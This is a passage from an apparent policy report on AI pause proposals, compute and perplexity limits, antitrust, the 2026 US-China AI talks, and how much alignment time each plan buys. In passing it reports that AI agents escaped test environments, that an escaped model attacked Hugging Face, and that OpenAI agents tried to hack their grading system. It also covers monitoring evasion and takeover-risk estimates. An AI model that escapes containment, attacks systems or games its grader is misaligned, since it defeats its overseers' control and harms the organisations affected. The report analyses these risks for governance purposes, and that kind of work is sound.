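### Limiting compute and pausing for five years

The response window shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If both countries stopped adding chips when the pause began, the catch-up time from Gan's equation would stay at about 15 months. The agreement could then hold as long as the payoffs and the cost of monitoring stayed the same.

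Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives another reason to limit chips first. Governments that freeze compute first can add more later, but if they let it grow, they would have to destroy valuable data centers to change course. Growth may also slow without an agreement. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects delays in expanding capacity to slow the growth of labs' total compute.

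If compute doubled every six months for five years, each country would end up with about 1,000 times its starting amount. The follower would then need only about 1.1 months to catch up, according to Gan's equation. For the agreement to stay worthwhile until nearly the end, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth as much as in the main example, and the leader would have to restart immediately. If restarting took a month, the leader would have only a few days to discover the breakout.

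Plan A allows less compute growth than this during its pause. In the plan's own figures, quoted by Forethought, total compute grows by 26 to 100 percent a year from 2034 to 2040. If compute doubled every year and everything else stayed as in Gan's main example, the agreement could hold until about month 42. At 58 percent a year, the middle of the range, it could hold until about month 65, slightly longer than the planned five years. But Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A permits the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so it might have to last longer.

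Other parts of Plan A would shorten the response window. The plan publishes research and gives China a larger share of the world's compute, so there might be no six-month lead by 2035. When Gan models the two countries as equal, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day. In that case, an agreement can begin only if a breakout must gain at least 6.89 months of progress to be decisive. If it must gain 12 months, the agreement lasts 12.4 months at his original rate of compute growth. Plan A also pauses at a higher level of capability, where AI would make research much faster.

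Inspections could let a pause hold much longer. Gan assumes that a cheating follower can secretly use its entire research program, but inspectors who had counted its chips would notice. If the follower could hide only 1.5 percent of its chips, its own research would be about an eighth as fast. In the main example, this would move the limit from month 18.9 to about month 55, even if the hidden stock grew as quickly as the declared one. If inspectors also counted every new chip, the hidden stock would not grow, and the response window would stop shrinking.

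A country could still expel the inspectors and openly use all its chips. The other country would know at once and could restart without losing its lead. But because of the compute built up during the pause, both countries might then have less time for alignment than if they had never paused.

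## Capability limits agreed between companies

AI companies could limit themselves without waiting for a treaty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

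Altman and Brockman want limits to continue even after researchers solve alignment, which is when MIRI's halt and Plan A are meant to end. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their argument that a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

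OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want shared rules. In September, after one of its agents broke out of a closed test environment, the company paused training and testing of its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". If every leading company had to pause at the same point, none would fall behind the others by doing so.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had suggested a way to measure progress. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower score is better.

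Suppose a test has only two tokens, and a model gives the correct token a probability of 80 percent the first time and 20 percent the second. Its log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, (0.22 + 1.61) / 2, or about 0.92. Its perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. If a better model raises the second probability to 30 percent, the log-perplexity falls to 0.71.

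OpenAI tests its models on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The scores below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, as in the example.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|
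| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Perplexity has one clear advantage over the limits on training operations in MIRI's draft treaty, which governments would have to keep lowering as algorithms improved. A perplexity score improves with better methods as well as with more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits.

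Deciding where to put the limit is much harder. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Companies that agreed to stop at a score of 0.70 would be guessing at the dangers and benefits of a model at that level. They may have to decide soon, because Pachocki thinks another burst of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027.

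### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve of pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and offered to work with others on shared measures. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each company tests on its own data and in its own units.

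Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
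| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

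Still, a limit on perplexity might slow development considerably. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same ratio held for the leading companies, an improvement that now takes 12 months would take about 23 under a limit, with a plausible range of 16 to 34. Ivanov calls this slowdown the most a limit could achieve, and is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. The ratio might not hold, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

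Kaplan expects companies under a perplexity limit to turn to reinforcement learning, and warns that this could be more dangerous. Such training can reward a model for cheating if the cheating produces a good score. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that during the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the system grading them. So a perplexity limit might slow progress but make the remaining progress riskier.

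Ivanov also objects that companies could manipulate the number by how they organize training or format the test. A company near the limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. He imagines a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

A milder trick would be enough. Suppose a model scores 0.70, and its developer trains it to assign one correct token in every hundred a probability of only one in a billion. That token contributes 20.7 to the total for those hundred tokens, which raises the average to 0.90, about the level of GPT-4. An inspector who checked individual predictions would notice such a crude trick. It would be harder to object if a company left most computer code out of pretraining and trained the model on it later, since there might be ordinary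 reasons to do that.

Kaplan would combine several measures: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI's Pachocki also proposed using more than one measure, basing limits on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two companies disagree less than they appear to. Neither has proposed a numerical limit.

### What counts as an adequate safeguard

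OpenAI's proposal would let companies continue as long as they could show that their safeguards were good enough. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticizes a similar approach, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that nobody currently knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on loose judgments under heavy pressure to approve, and would probably approve dangerous models.

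He also thinks that blocking deployment comes too late. Even if a company never releases a model, it may already have discovered methods that someone could steal. Limits on capability could avoid part of this problem if they applied during training, but the safeguards would still be difficult to judge. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki would keep each limit in place until researchers had better tools for monitoring models, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. This is more demanding than requiring a persuasive report, if the companies define in advance what the tools must be able to do.

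### Why Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy made a stronger promise than anything in OpenAI's proposal. It committed the company to pause if its models advanced faster than its safety measures, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not, but this leaves the company to judge the danger for itself.

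He wants to slow down through "pacing", in which companies continue to train models but take enough time to make each one safe. His September essay won quick support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, who said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture".

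Sacks has a point, since nothing prevents a company from slowing down today. But a company that slows down alone takes on all the disadvantages, and its competitors may still reach the same dangerous abilities a few months later. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. An agreement would reduce that pressure, but American law may prevent one.

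### Whether antitrust law is an obstacle

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, argues that the test should be whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation.

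Antitrust law would probably allow companies to share alignment research, but a promise not to build better models is much closer to what it prohibits. Arguing that the limits protect the public may not help. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from an engineers' society, which had claimed that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent even a coordinated and verified pause. Uncertainty about the law may itself discourage cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern inside the companies about this uncertainty, and Anthropic has asked regulators to say what they permit.

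Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption to start addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei thinks some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and will need government support. Both can be right, because a company can publish its scores, invite inspectors or adopt a limit on its own. The legal risk begins when companies promise each other to stop at the same point.

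The government could remove much of the antitrust risk. Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would help with shared research more than with shared limits, and it would not bind courts or private plaintiffs. A law that set the limits would be safer for the companies, because each would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors. Amodei now proposes legislation that includes limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Such a law would also cover companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

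### Who would check

Pachocki wants companies to agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. They would have the expertise to do this, but would be examining their competitors' secrets. Amodei prefers embedded evaluators, who are independent inspectors with offices, badges and laptops at the company. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Altman has said OpenAI will do the same.

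In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei says the accord encouraged steps similar to his own.

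Embedded evaluators, unlike outsiders, could examine unreleased models. To enforce a perplexity limit, they would need a test that works for every company. Ivanov's study suggests such a test is possible. He used text newer than any of the models' training data and adjusted for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. His main result changed little whether he used web pages, code or other text. Evaluators could run a similar test inside each company, but would still have to look for deliberate manipulation. They could report a violation but not punish it, so a voluntary agreement would rely on bad publicity and the other companies' threat to resume.

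### If Chinese developers stay out

Berkowitz reported in September that nobody in China was changing their mind in a similar way. Amodei accepts that this limits what American companies can do, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if the American companies slow down by more than their lead.

Suppose American companies have a six-month lead and Chinese companies keep up their present speed. If the American companies halve their speed, which is about the most Ivanov expects from a perplexity limit, China catches up after 12 months. In that time the Americans make six months' worth of their usual progress, so they gain six months for safety work. If they stop completely, China catches up after six months, and the gain is still six months. A larger slowdown therefore uses up the lead sooner without adding time for safety work, though slowing down rather than stopping gives researchers better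 models to study in the meantime.

Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to advance alignment. Public estimates of the American lead over China range from three to ten months, so American companies probably cannot gain that much time by slowing down on their own without falling behind. They could gain more if Chinese progress slowed along with theirs, as Kokotajlo expects.

If Chinese companies did join, part of the checking would be easy, because anyone can measure the perplexity of a published pretrained model without the developer's permission, as Ivanov did. But a company could keep its strongest model private, so a shared limit would require Chinese companies to admit evaluators too.

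## The US-China talks of 2026

Independent evaluators could enter Chinese AI companies only with Beijing's permission, so limits covering both countries would eventually require the two governments to negotiate. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials say the two leaders also promised to keep people involved in military decisions. They did not agree to slow AI development or to inspect each other's projects.

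Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that both governments would see the stakes and race. The concessions each side was willing to make are better evidence of whether he was right than the talks themselves, because rivals often negotiate while they arm.

### The September agreement in Washington

AI barely featured in the official results of the May summit. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's official summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. However, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

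By September both governments were discussing AI openly. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Less than two weeks later, Bessent was negotiating with Chinese officials over a channel for AI incidents.

Xi told Trump at the White House on September 24 that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He wanted them to prevent the misuse of AI together and keep the technology under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua's readout, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026). In the same readout, Trump says that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. But he also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he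 wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the same dialogue and channel but uses the term "AI".

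The US government now uses "super intelligence" (SI) for AI in general, while researchers reserve the term for systems far beyond human ability. This difference could cause trouble in a treaty, because a promise about "SI" might cover every chatbot on the market or only systems that nobody has built.

The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told ABC that the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management could make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

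### What the incident channel could do

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The channel would also let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

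Xinhua's report of the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), is much vaguer. It describes a dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but doesn't mention the testing or the channel. The article covered a whole gala dinner, so the omission may mean little. China had already confirmed the channel in September, but we have only Bessent's word for the plan to compare testing methods.

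The channel could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. The OpenAI model that escaped from a test in July attacked an American company. If it had attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have assumed that Washington had ordered it. An American official could have told them within hours that it was an accident. However, a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, so the Chinese officials would want evidence, such as the model's logs, which might also reveal a good deal about American AI.

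The channel would do less to prevent a breakout, because a government that secretly restarted a forbidden project would not report itself. It might still leave more time to respond, because American officials who noticed something suspicious at a Chinese data center could ask about it at once.

Neither government has published a threshold for sending an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it equally unclear what an alert would have to contain. In the talks before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. But the country where an accident happened would decide whether it was serious enough to report, and could choose not to report an embarrassing one.

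### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In the Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi addressed AI in one sentence, calling for more communication and coordination to prevent AI security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the US-China relationship as a whole.

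Some news reports went further. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, quoted Trump as saying that he and Xi agreed to work out joint safety measures. The Chinese readout mentions neither guardrails nor joint measures. The leaders probably agreed to negotiate some rules without settling what those rules would be.

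Bessent described a more specific agreement on CNBC the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese readout contains nothing about military AI. Xi's sentence about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but too general to confirm it.

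Bessent's two phrases could also lead to different rules. If the pledge covers all military decisions, a drone could not choose its own target. If it covers only major actions, a general might have to approve the start of a campaign but could leave the rest to machines. An officer who spends five seconds approving each AI-selected target is also "involved". Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. It would be difficult to verify because a weapon with a human operator can look exactly like one without.

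In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control. If Bessent is right, the new pledge extends that idea to other weapons. It might make an accidental war less likely. But it restricts only how armies use AI, so either country could honor it while racing to superintelligence.

| Subject | American accounts | Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|
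| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence", except when paraphrasing Trump |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed | Agreed |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Exchange of testing practices | Expected by Bessent | Absent from Xinhua's report of his speech |
| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control, with nothing on military use |
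| Joint safety measures | Trump says the leaders agreed to work them out | Xi calls for communication and coordination |

Another round of the AI dialogue was due by November under the September announcements. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but the Chinese readout contains no results from a separate round.

### New chip restrictions before the meeting

Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said on CNBC that the best chip China could still buy under license was Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier. He said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build up its own industry, and that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind".

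Neither country is behaving as one would expect in an all-out race. A government that thought superintelligence was a few years away and would decide everything would probably not sell its rival any AI chips, and a rival that agreed would buy all it could get. Washington still licenses sales of the H200 to China, and Beijing isn't buying many. China may want a supply that the United States can't cut off, which would make much more sense in a long competition than in a race its leaders expect to end by 2028.

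The restrictions could make a later agreement easier or harder. They slow China down, which gives the United States a little more time to respond to a Chinese breakout. They might also persuade China that it is losing, which is why it signs the deal in *AI 2040*. But as Chinese developers turn to domestic chips, American officials will have fewer sales records to help them check how many chips China has.

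CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington to test the détente. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, expects faster progress on farm trade than on AI or chips. He told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that the two sides may want to build trust by starting with something easy.

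Bessent insisted that the military pledge has "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he argued that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is close to what Aschenbrenner recommended, except that Bessent did not suggest using any of the lead to slow down.

### American and Chinese positions on wider rules

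Trump rejected global AI regulation at the APEC summit on the day he met Xi, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" and that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

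This position rules out a worldwide inspectorate more clearly than it rules out a deal with China. Plan A, for example, needs no global regulator, but it would have Chinese inspectors audit American data centers, which a president reluctant to add guardrails is unlikely to accept soon.

Chinese officials speak more warmly about cooperation, and some Chinese writing on the danger is now very direct. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

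The party journal essay counts against Aschenbrenner's assumption that a government worried enough to want a treaty would also want to win. A leadership that believed the essay's argument would have a reason to stop even without trusting Washington. But the essay does not set policy, and Xi's statements refer only to risks, misuse and human control. China also has a selfish reason to call for restraint while it is behind, since limits on the most capable systems would affect American companies first.

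Neither the United States nor China has joined the autumn's main international effort, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada and four other countries signed it on November 9 with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Next Web, the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no common limits on risk. Two weeks later, Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. The US government opposes global governance, so it is unlikely to support such a framework.

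### A first step or talk alongside a race

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison offers some hope, because Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and signed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972. MIRI's staged plan for its treaty also puts secure channels before limits. Exchanging test methods could be useful preparation, because officials who measure dangerous abilities the same way will find it easier to agree on which to restrict.

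But the first limits came nine years after the hotline, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew enormously in that time. At the same pace, the first US-China limits on AI would come in 2035, years after the date by which Kokotajlo gives even odds of fully automated AI research. The precedent is encouraging only if AI advances much more slowly than he expects, or diplomacy moves much faster than it did in the 1960s.

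For now, the evidence favors the more skeptical reading. Nothing the two governments have announced would require an American or Chinese company to delay a model. They have not agreed to count chips, admit inspectors, warn each other of large training runs or punish violations. The talks fit Costlow's view that arms control usually ratifies decisions states have already made, since both governments accepted commitments that required them to give up little.

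A step that carried real risk would be much better evidence that the two governments want arms control. If the United States told China about a serious accident with an unreleased model, it would reveal both a weakness and something about what its labs can build. A joint trial of verification equipment would also expose each side to some risk. The governments would be unlikely to take either step if they were only talking to improve relations.

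Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle the tariff cuts and decide what happens to a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027, which will take attention away from AI. The United States wants the G20 to stay out of AI governance, so any progress on AI would probably have to come from the two leaders' meeting.

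## How much time for alignment each proposal allows

The talks between Washington and Beijing have not yet delayed any AI system, so the only extra time alignment researchers can count on today comes from the American lead over China. The proposals differ greatly in how much time they would add, and most of the figures are based on judgment.

| Proposal | Time for alignment | Basis of the figure | Who must cooperate | What ends the time | What happens if it fails |
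|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year American lead | 6 months of delay | Author's example | Leading American labs | China gets close or steals the work | A close race with little time for safety |
| Two-month American lead | None | Author's judgment | Nobody | China is already close | A race without any pause |
| Pause by one country | 6 to 12 months | Authors' estimate (6), model output (12) | That country's labs | The rival catches up | The rival goes ahead without having slowed down |
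| Deterrence by sabotage | "Some years" | Authors' hope, with no estimate | Nobody has to sign, but rivals must believe the threats | A state hides or hardens its project, or doubts the threat | Sabotage, a race or possibly war |
| Limits among American companies | About 6 months with a six-month lead | Inference, since OpenAI's proposal gives no figure | All leading American companies | A company leaves or China catches up | The race resumes with a smaller lead |
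| Treaty to halt superintelligence | Possibly decades | Authors' judgment | The United States, China and most countries that could get enough chips | A breakout, a withdrawal, a much cheaper training method or a decision to resume | Sanctions or attacks, then perhaps a race |
| Plan A | About 10 years | Authors' scenario | The United States and China, later other countries with major AI programs | Researchers solve alignment or the deal collapses | Kill switches destroy new compute, or a much faster race begins |

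A lead, a one-country pause and limits among American companies all get their time for alignment from the same advantage over China, so the times can't be added together. If companies use a six-month lead to slow down, the government can't use the same six months for a pause. The measured lead is about three to ten months, which falls between Aschenbrenner's two cases.

Agreements could last much longer, but they are less likely. Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Ten years at those odds averages out to six months to two years. That average is misleading if alignment takes several years and a single year achieves little.

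Some people involved in the scenario want more than a decade. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one contributor preferred either a shutdown of more than 25 years or a version of Plan A that restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithms improve. The contributor thought restricting chips might allow 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Researchers would mostly have existing models to study under MIRI's treaty, whereas they would eventually have AI at the level of top human experts under Plan A.

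### Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt linked the time available for safety work to political will. His Plan A is a different proposal from the AI Futures Project's, although both rely on international cooperation and last about ten years.

| Greenblatt's plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | How they would use it |
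|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | Extensive safety research and slow, controlled development |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Alignment work, then a quick and possibly makeshift handoff to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Getting safety research out of AI with limited compute |
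| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Trying to build political will |

A handoff means letting AI systems manage the development of their successors. Greenblatt estimates the risk that AI takes control from people at 7 percent under his Plan A and 75 percent under his Plan E, with the other plans in between.

Extra time explains only part of the 68-percentage-point difference, because under Greenblatt's Plan A governments also want safety, cooperate to get it and put far more resources into it. A careless company might do much worse than 7 percent even with ten years, and nine months might be enough for a careful one to do much better than 75 percent.

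Greenblatt concludes that people should work mainly on his Plans C and D, and gives AI companies' staff and leaders a critical role. This makes sense if those situations are much more likely than Plan A. Suppose Plan A has a 5 percent chance of happening and Plan D a 40 percent chance. Work that reduces the risk under Plan D by two percentage points would reduce the overall risk by 0.8 points. Safety work useful only under Plan A could reduce the overall risk by 0.35 points at most, even if it removed the entire 7 percent risk under that plan. But on the same figures, making cooperation more likely by moving five percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would reduce the overall risk by 3.4 points.

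Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have since written an alignment roadmap for *AI 2040*, which describes what a responsible company should do with a lead of 1 to 12 months. They warn that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their advice. Kokotajlo estimates a 15 percent risk under the AI Futures Project's Plan A. His estimate isn't directly comparable to Greenblatt's 7 percent, because the two figures concern different plans and Kokotajlo's covers any total catastrophe.

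### What needs years and what compute can replace

Some alignment work has to be done in sequence. Researchers train a model, test it, find a fault, change the training and test again, and they can't test the next model until it is built. In the podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says that developers will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to restart some training with a different design. If they had to restart four times, and each restart took three months of training and three of testing, the restarts would take two years, however many researchers a lab hired.

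Kokotajlo thinks alignment work will probably take more than a year. He also expects safety work to slow development at each step. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed, much as a car can't be safe if its maker spends nothing on seat belts and airbags.

Aschenbrenner suggested that a leader could move compute into alignment instead of pausing. Gan assumes that adding compute to safety research has sharply diminishing returns. In his model, half of a lab's normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the compute that safety research receives. Raising safety's share of the lab's compute from 5 to 20 percent makes safety learning 1.5 times as fast, so a year of work takes eight months. If the lab stopped capability research and gave safety 55 percent of its compute, 11 times the original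 share, safety learning would be only about 2.2 times as fast.

In this model, more time greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe. The table gives that risk under two assumptions: safety research continues during a pause, and the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI.

| Pause | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None, both countries race | 80% |
| 12 months, leader only | 29% |
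| 12 months, both countries | 27% |
| 24 months, both countries | 7% |
| 36 months, both countries | 2.3% |
| 48 months, both countries | 1.5% |

A 12-month mutual pause is hardly safer than a 12-month pause by the leader alone. An agreement helps mainly because it can last longer, and in the model most of that benefit comes in the second year.

These results depend on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal level removes 64 percent of the risk at every later level of capability. He chose that rate so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, a target he took from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

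Safety work may carry over to stronger systems less well than Gan's model assumes. The *AI 2040* roadmap warns that lessons from models trained to imitate a misaligned AI might not transfer to a real one at all. In Gan's model, a year of work removes 64 percent of the later risk. If only half of what researchers learned carried over, that figure would fall to about 40 percent, and if none of it did, a long pause would achieve very little.

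This is an argument for studying gradually stronger systems, as Plan A would, instead of stopping at a low level of capability. But it applies less to theoretical work. One reader of *AI 2040* argued that the safest kind of alignment research will have little use for large amounts of compute for decades, so the world would be better off with less.

### Help from AI researchers

AI already speeds up the development of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

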